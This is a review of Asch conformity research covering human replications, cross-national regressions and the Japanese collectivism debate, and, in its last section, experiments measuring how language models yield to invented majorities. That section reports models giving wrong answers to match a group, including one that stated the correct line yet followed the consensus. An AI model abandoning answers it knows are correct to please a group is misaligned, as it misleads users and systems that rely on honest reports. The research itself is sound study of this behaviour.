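There is little evidence from the last few years. The atlas lists only two replications of Asch's monograph, neither from after 2023, but with so few listed, it may be missing newer ones. Sigmund Freud University's *The Asch-Conformity Experiment*, a project to repeat the study in online video meetings, ended in December 2023, and the university's project page reports no results. Adetula and colleagues consider only three studies, including Bond and Smith's meta-analysis, when they ask how Asch's findings have held up after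 seven decades.

For students who answer aloud in front of several unanimous strangers, a reasonable estimate of the current conformity rate is about a third. The best-documented figure is 33%, from Bern. Readers can calculate other statistics, such as the share of participants who conformed at least once, from Franzen and Mader's public *Dataset used in the publication* (2023). The rate may be lower elsewhere, as it was among 40 Japanese men (25%). None of these recent experiments took place in the United States or Britain, where most of the claims of a decline originated, so the present American rate could be near 20%, as the old trend implies, or as high as the Swiss one.

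## How the rate differs between countries

Asch's participants were American, as were most of those in the pooled experiments, while the recent replications come from Switzerland, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Japan. Bond and Smith concluded that people conform more in collectivist countries than in individualist ones, and some textbooks, such as *Culture and Psychology* (Worthy, Lavigne and Romero, 2025), report this without caveats. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on a small number of experiments outside Europe and North America. The evidence is especially weak for the most common comparison, between Japan and the United States.

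### Three surveys of values

Countries differ in individualism-collectivism, the priority people give to personal or group goals. According to the psychologist Harry Triandis, whose definition Bond and Smith adopt, people in individualist cultures find it acceptable to put their own goals ahead of those of their family, workplace or country when the two conflict. People in collectivist cultures think it more desirable to put the group's goals first.

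Bond and Smith expected more yielding in collectivist countries because they thought participants in Asch's experiment went along mainly to avoid standing out, while privately keeping their own opinion. That motive should be stronger where people care more about harmony with the group. If most yielders instead took the group's answers as evidence, countries might hardly differ, since collectivists have no obvious reason to trust other people's eyesight more than individualists do.

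Bond and Smith assigned each experiment its country's scores from three surveys, which were run by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and the business researcher Fons Trompenaars. None of the surveys included the experiments' participants.

| Survey | Respondents | Date | Measures used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstede | 88,000 employees of IBM in 67 countries | 1967–1973 | Individualism |
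| Schwartz | Teachers and students in 38 countries (only the students' scores used) | Published 1992–1994 | Affective autonomy, intellectual autonomy, conservatism |
| Trompenaars | About 15,000 employees of 30 multinational companies in 50 countries, three quarters of them managers | Published 1993 | Individualism-collectivism, achieved or ascribed status |

Hofstede based his individualism-collectivism index on what employees said they wanted from a job. Komisarof and Akaliyski list the items in *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (2025). Wanting personal time, freedom in how to do the work and challenging tasks counted towards individualism. Wanting training, good physical working conditions and full use of one's skills counted towards collectivism. It is hard to see why wanting good working conditions should indicate more devotion to the group than wanting challenging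 tasks.

Schwartz's questions are closer to the definition. He asked people to rate the importance of 56 values. Affective autonomy covers pleasure and an exciting life, intellectual autonomy covers curiosity and creativity, and conservatism covers security, tradition and conformity. Trompenaars used six questions that contrasted individual freedom with caring for others, and six on whether status should depend on achievement or on existing hierarchies.

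### What the three regressions found

Bond and Smith ran a separate regression for each survey, including the same eight features of the experiments as in their American analysis. Each standardized coefficient below gives the change in *d*, in standard deviations, when a country's score rises by one standard deviation and the other variables stay the same.

| Survey | Measure | Coefficient | Variation explained by the whole regression |
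|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstede | Individualism | −0.35 | 18% |
| Schwartz | Affective autonomy | −0.44 | 24% |
| | Intellectual autonomy | −0.28 | |
| | Conservatism | −0.32 | |
| Trompenaars | Collectivism | +0.22 | 22% |
| | Ascribed status | +0.22 | |

All six coefficients are statistically significant, and five have the expected sign. The exception is conservatism, which is associated with less yielding in the regression, although countries that value tradition and conformity would be expected to show more. Conservatism on its own is associated with more yielding, and its sign reverses only when the regression also includes the two autonomy scores. Across countries, it correlates with each of those scores at below −0.8, so its coefficient captures little separate information.

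Bond and Smith stress that the cultural measures had larger coefficients than any feature of the experiments, including majority size. That is true in the regressions using Hofstede's and Schwartz's measures. In the regression using Trompenaars's measure, the date of the experiment had a coefficient of −0.22, the same size as the cultural measure's.

Because the three surveys agree, the link between culture and conformity is less likely to come from an oddity in one survey's questions. But the three results are not independent confirmations, because each survey was compared with nearly the same set of conformity experiments. A regression with all the cultural measures together fitted practically no better than the one with Schwartz's alone.

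### The United States and Japan in percentage points

The Hofstede regression is the easiest to convert into a conformity rate. Its unstandardized coefficient is −0.007, so *d* falls by 0.007 for each extra point of individualism.

1. The original score for the United States is 91 out of 100, according to Hot Air's *New research* (2021). The figure usually quoted for Japan is 46. That fits the ranking in *Japanese Collectivism*, a chapter by the psychologist Yohtaro Takano, where the United States comes first of 40 countries and Japan 22nd.
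2. The gap is 45 points, and 45 × 0.007 is about 0.3.
3. At 27 to 32 percentage points per unit of *d*, that is a difference of 9 to 10 points.

If an American experiment found a rate of 29%, the same experiment in Japan in the same year should therefore find 38% or 39%.

Without the other features in the regression, the coefficient is only −0.004, and the expected difference shrinks to five or six points, mainly because the regression no longer adjusts for the year of the experiment. Individualism correlates at −0.47 with the year, because researchers tended to work in collectivist countries later. If conformity was falling everywhere, rates in these later experiments should have been low, so an ordinary rate in, say, Brazil in 1980 would suggest a high underlying level. The published correlations imply that adjusting for the year accounts for about three quarters of the difference between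 the two standardized coefficients.

The adjustment is right only if conformity fell in Brazil and Japan as it did in the United States. Most of the information about change over time comes from the 97 American experiments, and Bond and Smith consider it highly unlikely that cultural change had the same effect on conformity in every country. A country difference of about 5 to 10 points is therefore a fairer summary of the Hofstede regression than 9 to 10, even if the scores are accurate.

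### Few countries and a few very large effects

The American experiments all have the same individualism score, so together they provide only one data point for comparing countries. The other 36 experiments cover 16 countries, ten of which had only one experiment each. Only 16 experiments took place outside Europe and North America: five in Japan, three in Brazil, and eight across Fiji, Hong Kong, Africa and the Middle East.

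Hofstede's survey did not provide a separate score for every sample. Kuwait and Lebanon share one for Arab countries, and Bond and Smith used India's score for a sample of Indian Fijians. They left out the experiments from Zaire, Zimbabwe and those on native Fijians, for which they had no score. This leaves 130 experiments but only 14 national or regional scores. The significance test treats the 130 experiments as independent evidence about culture. However, anything else that distinguishes a country, such as the habits of the one laboratory that ran the experiment there, would look like an effect of its values. Filling in the missing scores with averages or neighbouring countries' scores gave very similar results, but it added no measured scores.

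The weighted mean effect is 0.92 for both the American experiments and the full collection, so the 36 experiments from elsewhere must also average about 0.9. The United States has the highest individualism score and so should have the lowest conformity, but ten of the 36 were British, and Britain scores almost as high. The evidence for a cultural effect comes from differences among small groups of the non-American experiments.

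Three of the four largest effects in the collection come from these groups: 3.20 among Indian Fijians, 3.11 among Japanese students facing friends, and 2.72 in Zimbabwe. They are probably less extreme than they look, because *d* rises both when participants yield more often and when their error rates vary less. No experiment had an error rate above 60%, so an effect of 3.20 requires the individual error rates to have a standard deviation of at most about 19 percentage points, compared with 32 in Asch's main experiment. Participants in Fiji must have yielded often, but their error rates also varied unusually little.

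Outliers do not seem to have created the cultural pattern. Very large effects get little weight in the regression, and all three cultural measures remained significant when Bond and Smith removed four outliers from the Schwartz regression for experiments with Asch's 1956 lines. They did not report a similar check for the Hofstede regression.

The scores also describe people other than the participants. A student in a 1985 experiment might be assigned a national score based on IBM employees who answered a questionnaire before 1973. Bond and Smith argue that such mismatches make the effect of values look smaller than it is. Random mismatches would do that, but scores that are wrong in the same direction for a whole region could create a difference or hide one. National averages also hide much of the variation within a country. Matsumoto and colleagues found large differences in individualist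 and collectivist tendencies within Japan, between groups and between individuals.

### New scores for the same countries

Work since 2020 has changed the measurement of individualism more than the evidence on conformity. In 2023, Hofstede Insights, a consultancy now called The Culture Factor, replaced its individualism scores. Its *Frequently asked questions* attributes the change to a survey of 56 countries in 2015 and 2016, which later studies extended to 102. According to Komisarof and Akaliyski, the new scores place East Asian countries near the middle or towards the individualist end, close to the United States. By these scores, the most collectivist countries are in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia.

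The University of Sussex's *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes* describes a separate reanalysis, which found that Hofstede's data made the English-speaking West look 27 points too individualist and East Asia 22 points too collectivist. In the worked example, these corrections would lower the American score to 64 and raise the Japanese score to 68. This would remove the 45-point gap and the reason to expect more conformity in Japan. The corrections are regional averages, so they may not be exactly right for either country, but an error of a few points would not restore much of the gap.

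The new scores do not overturn the old ranking everywhere. The reanalysis's supplement, *Online Supplementary Materials (SOM) for “Individualism-Collectivism”*, compares measures across 37 countries. Hofstede's index correlates at 0.70 to 0.79 with four other measures, one of them based on Schwartz's values, while those four correlate at 0.81 to 0.92 with one another. This is a reason to trust Bond and Smith's Schwartz regression, which also fitted best, more than their Hofstede regression.

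One reason for caution about the replacement scores is that a survey from 2015 may describe students of the 1960s no better than the survey of IBM's employees did. *Launching new Hofstede culture comparison tool*, a page on Hofstede's own website, objects that the new scores give "some counter-intuitive results", but this objection is weak if the old scores helped to form the intuitions. Using the new scores would also require a new estimate of the regression coefficient, because −0.007 applies only to the original scale.

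### Africa, Fiji, the Middle East and Brazil

Most researchers outside the United States compared their results with Asch's. Experiments in Fiji (Chandra, 1973) and Ghana (McKissack, 1971) found more conformity than he did, and one in Germany (Timaeus, 1968) found less. Results from Kuwait (Amir, 1984) and Brazil (Rodrigues, 1982) were similar to his. Whittaker and Meade (1967) had a better design because they tested people in several countries themselves. Participants in Brazil, Lebanon and Hong Kong conformed about as much as Asch's, and those in Zimbabwe conformed more.

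Asch's 37% is high even for his own procedure, since the closest replications, most of them American, average 25%. A rate near Asch's in Kuwait or Lebanon is therefore consistent with people in a collectivist country conforming about ten points more than a typical American sample, although some researchers took the similar results as a sign that culture makes little difference. Bond and Smith note that researchers who compared their results with the classic experiments ignored the many American replications and often overlooked the margin of error.

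The result from Zaire is harder to reconcile with the theory. Claeys (1967) found that students there conformed no more than those in a comparable American study, although their society placed a high value on conforming to group norms. The control participants erred on 15% of trials, so the lines may have been harder to judge, and the group may not have caused many of the errors made under group pressure. If participants erred on 30% of critical trials, for example, the group would account for only about half of those errors. Subtracting the control errors, as Bond and Smith do, makes the effect of culture look weaker still. None of the three surveys had a score for Zaire, so Bond and Smith's main regressions left out this unfavourable result. They also left out the favourable result from Zimbabwe for two of the three surveys.

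In Fiji, Chandra found that Indian Fijians conformed more than native Fijians. A single national score would not show this difference, or the one in Britain between white students and unemployed West Indians.

The high rates from Fiji, Ghana and Zimbabwe fit the new map of individualism at least as well as the old one, because the new map places the most collectivist countries in Africa and South Asia rather than East Asia. But this comparison only roughly matches four or five experiments to regions, and Zaire would be an exception on either map.

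### Friends and strangers in Japan

Frager (1970) repeated Deutsch and Gerard's experiment with Japanese students and found less conformity than among the Americans. He also found some anticonformity, in which people move away from the group's answer. His students sat in booths, and the others in the group were strangers. Several psychologists have since attributed his result to the use of strangers. They argue that collectivists distinguish more sharply than individualists between their own groups and everyone else, and owe harmony only to their own groups.

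Williams and Sogon (1984) provided the main evidence for this explanation. Their Japanese participants conformed much more when the majority were friends than when they were strangers. *Paper Review* (2024), a blog post about a later experiment by Takano and Sogon (2008), gives Williams and Sogon's mean rate as 25%, presumably for strangers. It gives 22.5% for the later experiment, which examined conformity within in-groups rather than among strangers. Franzen and Mader's figure of 25% for 40 Japanese men appears to refer to Takano and Sogon's experiment, and the difference from 22.5% is negligible with a sample of that size.

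*Paper Review* contrasts the 22.5% with Asch's 36.8% and treats the gap as evidence against the common view of Japanese people. The closest replications of Asch's procedure are a better comparison, and their average of 25% is only slightly higher than 22.5%. The 22.5% also doesn't clearly contradict the Hofstede regression. The regression's date coefficient implies that *d* falls by 0.009 per year, or 0.36 over the roughly 40 years since the median experiment. That would cancel the 0.3 increase expected from Japan's lower individualism and give a predicted rate just under 30%, which differs from 22.5% by well within the margin of error for 40 people. Neither this result nor Williams and Sogon's 25% suggests unusually high conformity, but two results are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

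Support for the explanation based on friendship is mixed. Matsuda (1985) compared three kinds of relationship between Japanese participants and the majority, and expected the most conformity at a moderate level of intimacy, because close friends tolerate disagreement, but did not find the expected differences. Takano and Sogon found a low rate within in-groups, where the explanation predicts a high one. In Mori and Arai's experiment with filter glasses, the members of each group knew one another, yet the men did not conform to the majority. The evidence for a contrast between friends and strangers in Japan therefore comes largely from Williams and Sogon.

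If the explanation is correct, collectivists should have yielded no more than individualists, and perhaps less, because most majorities were strangers. Bond and Smith found that collectivists yielded more, and suggest that participants may have seen unknown fellow students as members of their own group. In the British experiment by Abrams and colleagues, studying the same subject as the majority was enough to affect how much participants conformed. But none of the 133 experiments directly measured whether participants thought of the majority as part of their own group.

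### The challenge to Japanese collectivism

Takano has argued for almost three decades that the image of Japanese people as collectivists is a stereotype. With Eiko Osaka (1997), he reviewed ten studies that compared Japan with the United States. Two conformity experiments and five questionnaire studies found no substantial difference. In two experiments on cooperation and one questionnaire study, Japanese students were more individualistic than American students. Takano and Osaka later extended the review to 15 studies in *An Unsupported Common View*, and only Hofstede's survey supported the common view. They dismissed that survey because its individualism factor had little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. Hofstede's questions about training and working conditions make their criticism easy to accept.

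In *Japanese Collectivism*, Takano describes how the image spread through popular books on the Japanese character. He cites two sociologists, Yoshio Sugimoto and Ross Mouer, who checked the evidence in some of these books and found that one bestseller gave none for 69% of its descriptive statements. They also showed that anecdotes could easily support the opposite view. For example, Japan's traditional sports, such as sumo and judo, set one person against another, while the most popular Western sports are team games. The image was therefore poorly supported, though it could still be true.

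Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier (2002) reviewed broader evidence from many countries. As Yuki and Takemura (2014) summarize it, North Americans were more individualistic than people almost anywhere else, but they were also very high in collectivism. They scored higher in collectivism than the Japanese on some measures and did not differ significantly from Koreans. If people can be high in both, a single scale from individualism to collectivism cannot describe them, and a high American score for individualism does little to predict how much Americans will defer to a group.

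Psychologists disagreed about a further review that Takano and Osaka published in 2018. In *The “common view” and the “cultural binary”* (2018), Vignoles found the lack of support for the common view striking and thought the problem went beyond these two countries to the habit of dividing cultures into two types. In *Common view by whom?* (2018), Hamamura and Takemura called the conclusion misguided and criticized the review's method.

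One objection to such reviews is that people answer questionnaires by comparing themselves with those around them. A Japanese student who is cooperative by American standards may rate herself as average because her friends are just as cooperative. Experiments that changed the comparison group found more of the expected difference between East Asians and North Americans. This objection weakens the questionnaire evidence on both sides, including Hofstede's, but it does not apply to conformity experiments, which measure what people do. But those experiments provide little evidence against a Japanese difference, since Takano and Osaka's first review included only two of them.

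### Studies with other tasks

Some of the best-known research on culture and conformity did not use Asch's line task, so its rates are not comparable with his. John Berry compared the Temne, a farming people in Sierra Leone, with the Inuit of Baffin Island, who lived by hunting and fishing. He told participants how other members of their community had supposedly answered, instead of seating them among a majority. He argued that societies that store food raise children to be obedient, while hunters need self-reliance. As he expected, the Temne conformed more, but his later research in Australia, New Guinea and North America supported the theory less strongly. He also found signs that contact with Western society reduced the differences.

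Stanley Milgram (1961) had students judge sounds and found that Norwegians conformed more than the French. Both countries are Western and individualist, so individualism-collectivism explains that gap poorly. Other studies found more conformity among Chinese and Brazilian participants than among Americans. Boldt (1976) tested communal values more closely by comparing two North American Anabaptist groups, only one of which lived communally. He expected the communal group to conform more but found no significant difference. Together these studies suggest that conformity varies between peoples, but not always according to how individualist or collectivist they are.

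### When agreeing is good manners

The rates may not measure the same thing in every country. Bond and Smith point out that words such as "conformity" and "yielding" sound negative because Western cultures value speaking one's mind. Where people value harmony more, someone who privately disagrees with seven others about a line may agree in public out of tact, because contradicting them could seem rude. Hodges and Geyer make a related argument about Asch's American students.

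Concern for other people's embarrassment could explain the difference between countries. A participant who gives the right answer implies that everyone else has made a fool of themselves. Bond and Smith cite theories that people in individualist cultures worry mostly about their own loss of face, while those in collectivist cultures also worry about the group's. Someone who worries about the group's loss of face has a reason to repeat a wrong answer even if they neither fear ridicule nor doubt their own view of the lines.

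Advertising provides some indirect evidence that attitudes to agreement differ between countries. Worthy and colleagues describe a study by Kim and Markus (1999), in which American magazine advertisements tended to appeal to uniqueness and Korean ones to conformity. One Korean example was "Seven out of 10 people use this product". But that slogan also uses other people's choices as evidence of quality, so it does not show that readers wanted to be polite or to fit in.

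The yielding rate counts answers regardless of motive, so the tact argument does not change it. But the argument undermines the inference that a country with a higher rate has a more submissive national character. It also makes a collectivist country's rate a poor measure of how much weight people there give to others' judgments, because a participant may agree out of politeness while giving those judgments no weight. The line task may also understate cultural differences in deference, because Bond and Smith expected larger differences on matters of opinion.

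Having participants answer privately could test why conformity differs between countries, and theories of culture make conflicting predictions about the result. If people conform out of tact, most of the difference should disappear when the group can't see their answers, because disagreeing would no longer embarrass anyone. Triandis's account implies that collectivists have adopted the group's goals as their own, so their answers should change less between public and private. Bond and Smith could not compare the effect of answering privately across cultures because too few experiments hid the participant's answer from the majority.

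## What a language model's yielding rate measures

Researchers can measure how often a language model gives a majority's wrong answer, as Asch did with students, and express both results as percentages. But the model receives a text containing a question and some invented answers instead of facing a group. How often it yields depends on how the researchers word that text, which wrong answer they choose and which replies they count as yielding.

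### From a classroom to a prompt

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, replaced Asch's lines with questions and answers in a dialogue, and compared the model's reply with its original answer. Across 57 academic subjects, models conformed more in the subjects they knew less well. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a larger test, BenchForm, from reasoning problems. They found that conformity grew with the size of the majority and the length of the interaction.

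Later tests mostly follow the same pattern. In the version by Soffer and colleagues, a trial has four steps:

1. The researchers write standing instructions. These state that the model is taking part in a study, that exactly one option is correct, and that it should reply with a letter only.
2. The model answers the question alone.
3. In a new session, with no trace of the first, the model receives the same question followed by a list headed "Previous participants' responses". Participants 1 to 7 all give the same wrong letter, without reasons.
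4. A final line states that it is the model's turn, and a program records the letter it gives.

One question describes a student's proposal about plant growth and asks whether it is a conclusion, a hypothesis, a theory or a statement. The right answer is "hypothesis", but all seven participants choose "theory".

The other participants do not exist, but Soffer and colleagues argue that this matters little. A model working with other models receives their answers as text, so it can't distinguish an invented answer from a real one. Inventing the answers lets the experimenter control exactly what the subject is told, which is also why Asch scripted his confederates' answers.

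### Two measures from one table

Suppose a model answers 100 questions alone, and then answers them again after a unanimous wrong majority:

| Answer alone | Correct with the group | Majority's error with the group | Another error with the group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54 | 12 | 4 | 70 |
| The majority's error | 3 | 15 | 2 | 20 |
| Another error | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 59 | 32 | 9 | 100 |

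One common measure is the share of all answers that repeat the majority's error. Here it is 32 out of 100, or 32%, which is the yielding rate as defined for people. The other measure starts from the questions that the model got right alone, and gives the share on which it abandoned the right answer for the majority's. That is 12 out of 70, or 17%. (Some researchers might also count the four switches to another wrong answer, which would make it 23%.)

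The first measure is higher mainly because it includes 15 answers that were the same with and without the group. Subtracting the 20% of answers that matched the majority's error when the model answered alone leaves a rise of 12 percentage points. Depending on the measure, the same model yields about as often as Asch's students or about half as often.

The choice would hardly have mattered with Asch's lines, because his control students erred on only 0.7% of critical comparisons. Models often make many more errors when answering alone, so the second measure is usually fairer. But it counts lucky guesses as knowledge, and a model that guesses among three options is right a third of the time.

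### Twelve models against Asch's 32%

Soffer and colleagues used the second measure. They tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks. One task was a text version of Asch's line judgment. Four were sets of science questions, three were logic puzzles about the order of several objects, and one was a harder exam with up to ten options per question.

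On average, the models switched from a correct answer to the majority's on 13.3% of trials, compared with the 32% that Soffer and colleagues cite from Asch's 1951 chapter. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, yielded on 40.8% of trials, and no other model exceeded 16.9%. Without Llama-3.2-3B, the average would be 10.8%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering halved the average to 6.7%.

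In an appendix to their paper, Soffer and colleagues conclude that models conform less often than humans do, except on tasks the models find hard. The six models that solved at least 70% of the questions when answering alone yielded on 10.4% of trials. Of the 108 model-task combinations, 14 had a yielding rate above 32%. When the models answered alone, median accuracy was 48.5% in those combinations and 69.0% in the rest.

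Five of the 14 came from the line task, all of them from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Soffer and colleagues had drawn each line as a row of equals signs, four for each unit of length. Alone, the four largest models matched 96% of these lines correctly, but the two smallest matched 48%. If those two could solve some trials and picked at random among the three options on the rest, they solved 22% and got another 26% right by chance. More than half of the correct answers they could later abandon would then be lucky guesses. A model in that position is like Deutsch and Gerard's man with his eyes closed, who has good reason to trust people who can see.

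The line task also makes up only one ninth of the average, so the 13.3% mostly reflects how models answer exam questions and logic puzzles, for which Asch has no human figure. The best evidence that models yield less than his students comes from the four largest models, which yielded more than 20% of the time in only two of 36 model-task pairs.

That conclusion holds for unlabelled participants. In another part of the study, the instructions said the model had passed a safety check. When the seven participants had passed it too, the average rate rose to 23.5%. When they had not, it fell to 2.9%. The highest average, 35.8%, came when one of the seven participants gave the correct answer but, unlike the model and the other six, had not passed the check. A few words about the participants can therefore move the average for the same 12 models from far below the 32% to above it. The gap between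 23.5% and 2.9% also shows that the models were not just continuing a row of identical letters, since the row was the same in both cases.

Models and people may behave differently even where their rates are similar. One correct ally removed most of the group's influence on Asch's participants, but with unlabelled participants it left the models' average almost unchanged, at 14.1%. The small and medium-sized models mostly stopped giving the wrong answer only as the correct participants approached or reached a majority of the seven, as if their answers depended on how many participants were on each side.

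### Plausible alternatives and plain errors

Multiple-choice exams do not control how wrong an incorrect answer is. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) varied this in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. They wanted a task as natural for a model as comparing lines is for a person, so they chose filling in a missing word, which resembles what models do in training. They tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ten sentences.

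Each model first filled each blank 100 times. The replies varied because the models choose words partly at random. A word that appeared in at least 5% of the replies counted as already favoured by the model. Another model then supplied words that the tested model had never written, at a near, medium or far distance in meaning from its most frequent word.

The model then answered a multiple-choice question with two of these words and two fillers as options. It answered 100 times alone and 100 times after seeing 1, 2, 5 or 10 invented participants choose whichever of the two words it had chosen less often. The shift is the share of replies that matched the participants' choice minus the share that gave the same word when the model answered alone.

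With ten participants, and the model's most frequent word as the alternative, the average shifts were:

- 49 points towards another word the model already favoured
- 30 points towards a near word
- 24 points towards a medium word
- 0 points towards a far word

The shift towards a favoured word was 22 points with one participant, grew until there were five participants, and then changed little. It differed between models, from an average of 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each of those averages is based on only eight questions, because most models favoured few words per sentence.

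In one sentence, about hikers motivated by stories of the view at the top, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had to choose the adjective describing the view. It never chose "spectacular" over "breathtaking" when it answered alone, but it chose "spectacular" all 100 times after five participants had done so. When the participants chose "obstructed", it never followed them.

The change to "spectacular" is as large as a shift can be, but the model made no mistake, because both words fit. This was therefore not a critical trial in Asch's sense, and the 49 points are not a yielding rate comparable to his 32% or 37%. Near words have the same problem, since writing "anxiety" is hardly an error when the model would otherwise have written "dread".

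The far word is the closest counterpart to Asch's plainly wrong lines, and none of the six models shifted towards it by more than two points. On this comparison, people yielded on about a third of trials and the models almost never did. Asch's participants also erred nearly as often when the majority chose the worse of the two wrong lines as when it chose the better one, whereas the models shifted a lot towards the smaller error and almost not at all towards the larger one.

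The comparison probably makes the models look better than they should. A far word often reverses the meaning of the sentence, as "full" does for a gallery that was almost empty, whereas Asch's majority was wrong by only an inch or two. The far condition may therefore be more extreme than anything in his main experiment.

Other models did repeat a majority's plain errors. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, gave open-weight models pictures of lines, colours and dots, with two options for each. The models answered correctly when the prompt contained no other answers. As the number of wrong answers in the prompt rose to ten, some models became almost certain to repeat them. The models yielded more on harder comparisons. Larger models conformed less on simple tasks but were still vulnerable to the majority's influence on tasks at the limit of their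 abilities. So the near-zero result for far words may reflect an easy task and strong models rather than a general resistance to plain errors.

A model can also become less likely to choose an answer after a group has chosen it. In one of Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's questions, a model chose "deserted" over "empty" 43% of the time when alone, but only 2% of the time after ten participants had chosen "deserted". Two of their questions showed a statistically significant decrease of this kind.

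### Do models yield in order to fit in?

The sensitivity to plausible answers suggests that models treat the participants' replies as evidence, which is informational influence. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto et al., 2026) tests for normative influence by using a question with no correct answer. The prompt describes a meeting of 20 people who must vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. It assigns the model a private preference for one fruit and reports that several other people prefer the other. The researchers counted how often the model voted against its assigned preference.

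The main comparison changes one sentence, which makes the ballot either secret or named, so that everyone can see how the model voted. If the others' opinions matter only as evidence, an audience should make no difference. With four people on the other side, four of the six models switched more often when the ballot was named. A fifth, GPT-5.1, switched about as often with either ballot, but much more often when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. None of these changes affected Llama-3.1-8B.

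In both conditions, other people's taste in fruit provides the same evidence about what the group will enjoy, so that evidence cannot explain the difference. Bellina and colleagues also found that, on tasks that did have a correct answer, most of their models conformed more when answers were public, so the effect is not limited to fruit.

Whether "normative" fits is less clear. Deutsch and Gerard's definition depends on what a person wants, but Bito and colleagues changed only what the prompt said about an audience. A model may have learned from human writing that people go along with a group when their names are on the ballot, and continue the story that way. The sentence about performance reviews is close to an instruction on how to behave. The model also loses nothing by giving up its preference, because the prompt assigned it that preference a few lines earlier.

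*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tests part of this objection by removing lines from the prompts of eight models. In its simulated discussions, dissenting agents are normally given the goal of fitting in and told that the others appear supportive. Removing the goal lowered conformity by 14 points on average, and removing the statement about support lowered it by about three. Some conformity remained without either, so the instructions do not produce all of it. The rest may be informational, since the agents still see what the others say.

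Bito and colleagues also measured how the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B changed when they added the named ballot, and how it changed when they added a line saying that the others had inspected the room. They found that the two changes pointed in different directions in roughly the first 25 layers, and they suggest that the two kinds of conformity may have different mechanisms. But the two prompts also contain different sentences, which would produce different activity even if the model processed both in the same way. A better test would word each kind of influence in several ways and check whether the differences persist.

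The experiment shows that statements about an audience change how models vote. Whatever the cause, this effect matters to anyone who builds systems in which models vote. The experiment does not show that a model has anything like the discomfort Asch's participants described.

### The room, the reputation and the lines

Asch's participants sat among people who could see and hear them, and many would meet those people again. Soffer and colleagues note that a model belongs to no group, has no reputation to protect and faces no penalty for disagreeing alone. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou likewise think social pressure has no meaningful counterpart in a model.

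A language model doesn't see or hear the other respondents, and researchers can control for this by testing people under the same condition. The Crutchfield procedure already hides participants from one another, and people can read on a screen the same list of answers that a model receives. Any remaining difference between people and models would then not come from faces or voices.

Researchers cannot give a model a reputation in the same way. They can describe consequences in a prompt, as the named ballot does, but a person in a laboratory faces real ones. Researchers can test whether such descriptions change the yielding rate, but the result should not be called a measure of social pressure.

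Asch's participants also answered 18 times in a row, and those who began by resisting mostly went on resisting. The models in these tests usually get each question in a new conversation, so they have no earlier public answer to stay consistent with. Researchers could reproduce Asch's sequence by keeping all 18 questions in one conversation, although the model's earlier errors would then be part of its input.

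Replacing sight with text can also make the task much harder or much easier. The first safeguard is to test the model alone on the same items and report its accuracy. Filtering for correct answers lets lucky guesses through, so it is safer to use items that the model gets right almost every time, across several wordings. Showing pictures to a model that can process them, as Bellina and colleagues did, is closer to Asch's procedure. Choosing a task that suits the model, as Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did, makes its answers more natural but prevents a direct comparison with Asch's line task.

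### One model in place of many people

Asch's 123 participants differed greatly from one another, but a researcher who asks one model the same question 123 times has tested only one subject. Samples from one model resemble one another far more than people do, a problem that Bose (2026) calls "population collapse" in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*.

Bose encountered this problem in a different experiment, in which each sample stated a preference and estimated how many others shared it. People usually overestimate how many others agree with them. The model's samples seemed to underestimate this number by 4 to 18 points, but only because they agreed with one another much more than people would.

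The share of people who yielded at least once describes how many individuals gave in. Repeated sampling also makes this measure useless for a model, because it then mostly reflects the number of trials. Suppose a model has a 13.3% chance of yielding on each trial, independently of the others. Its chance of yielding at least once in 12 trials is 1 − 0.867^12, or 82%. That is higher than the 76% of Asch's participants who erred at least once, although the model yields on a far smaller share of trials than they did.

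The amount of randomness in a model's replies also affects what its yielding rate measures. Bito and colleagues repeated each condition 120 times, but set three of their six models to the least random setting and two more close to it. At these settings, a model gives nearly the same reply to the same prompt each time, so 120 replies provide little more information than a few would and cannot be treated as the answers of 120 voters.

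A partial remedy is to test many models and treat each as one participant, as Soffer and colleagues did in their significance tests. But their 12 models came from only three families, and models in the same family share much of their training. Varying the questions and wording shows whether a model's rate holds across prompts or is specific to one, but it doesn't add participants.

Giving each sample a personality is a less promising solution. When Bose added one sentence describing the model as skeptical and comfortable disagreeing with others, all three models tested stopped yielding. The yielding rate of a group of such characters would therefore mostly reflect how the researcher wrote them.

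### Knowledge of Asch's experiment

Language models learn from text that includes many descriptions of Asch's experiment and its result, so a model may conform because it has learned that conformity comes next in such descriptions.

Bose tested this with five scripted participants and 120 critical trials per condition. Half the prompts named the Asch experiment, and half presented the same task as a routine exercise. Bose also replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols that had to match, to see whether an effect depended on the familiar materials. Without any personality description, the yielding rates were:

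| Model | Lines, not named | Lines, named | Symbols, not named | Symbols, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never yielded when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but yielded on five trials in six when it did. When it yielded, it stated the correct line and then wrote that it was following the group's consensus. Some of Asch's participants also knew the right answer and gave the group's wrong one, but they had not been told which experiment they were in.

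The name alone had little effect on the two Llama models. When the prompt also described the model as warm and cooperative, Llama 3.3 70B yielded on 46.2% of trials with lines and 3.8% with symbols. We would expect this difference from a model that reproduces a particular experiment it has learned about. But the symbols may also have been harder to match, so familiarity may not be the only difference between the materials.

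Another possible explanation for the effect of the name "Asch conformity experiment" is that the word "conformity" might prompt a model to conform. Bose proposes putting the name of a different experiment in the prompt and checking whether the behaviour matches the name or the task, but has not yet run that test.

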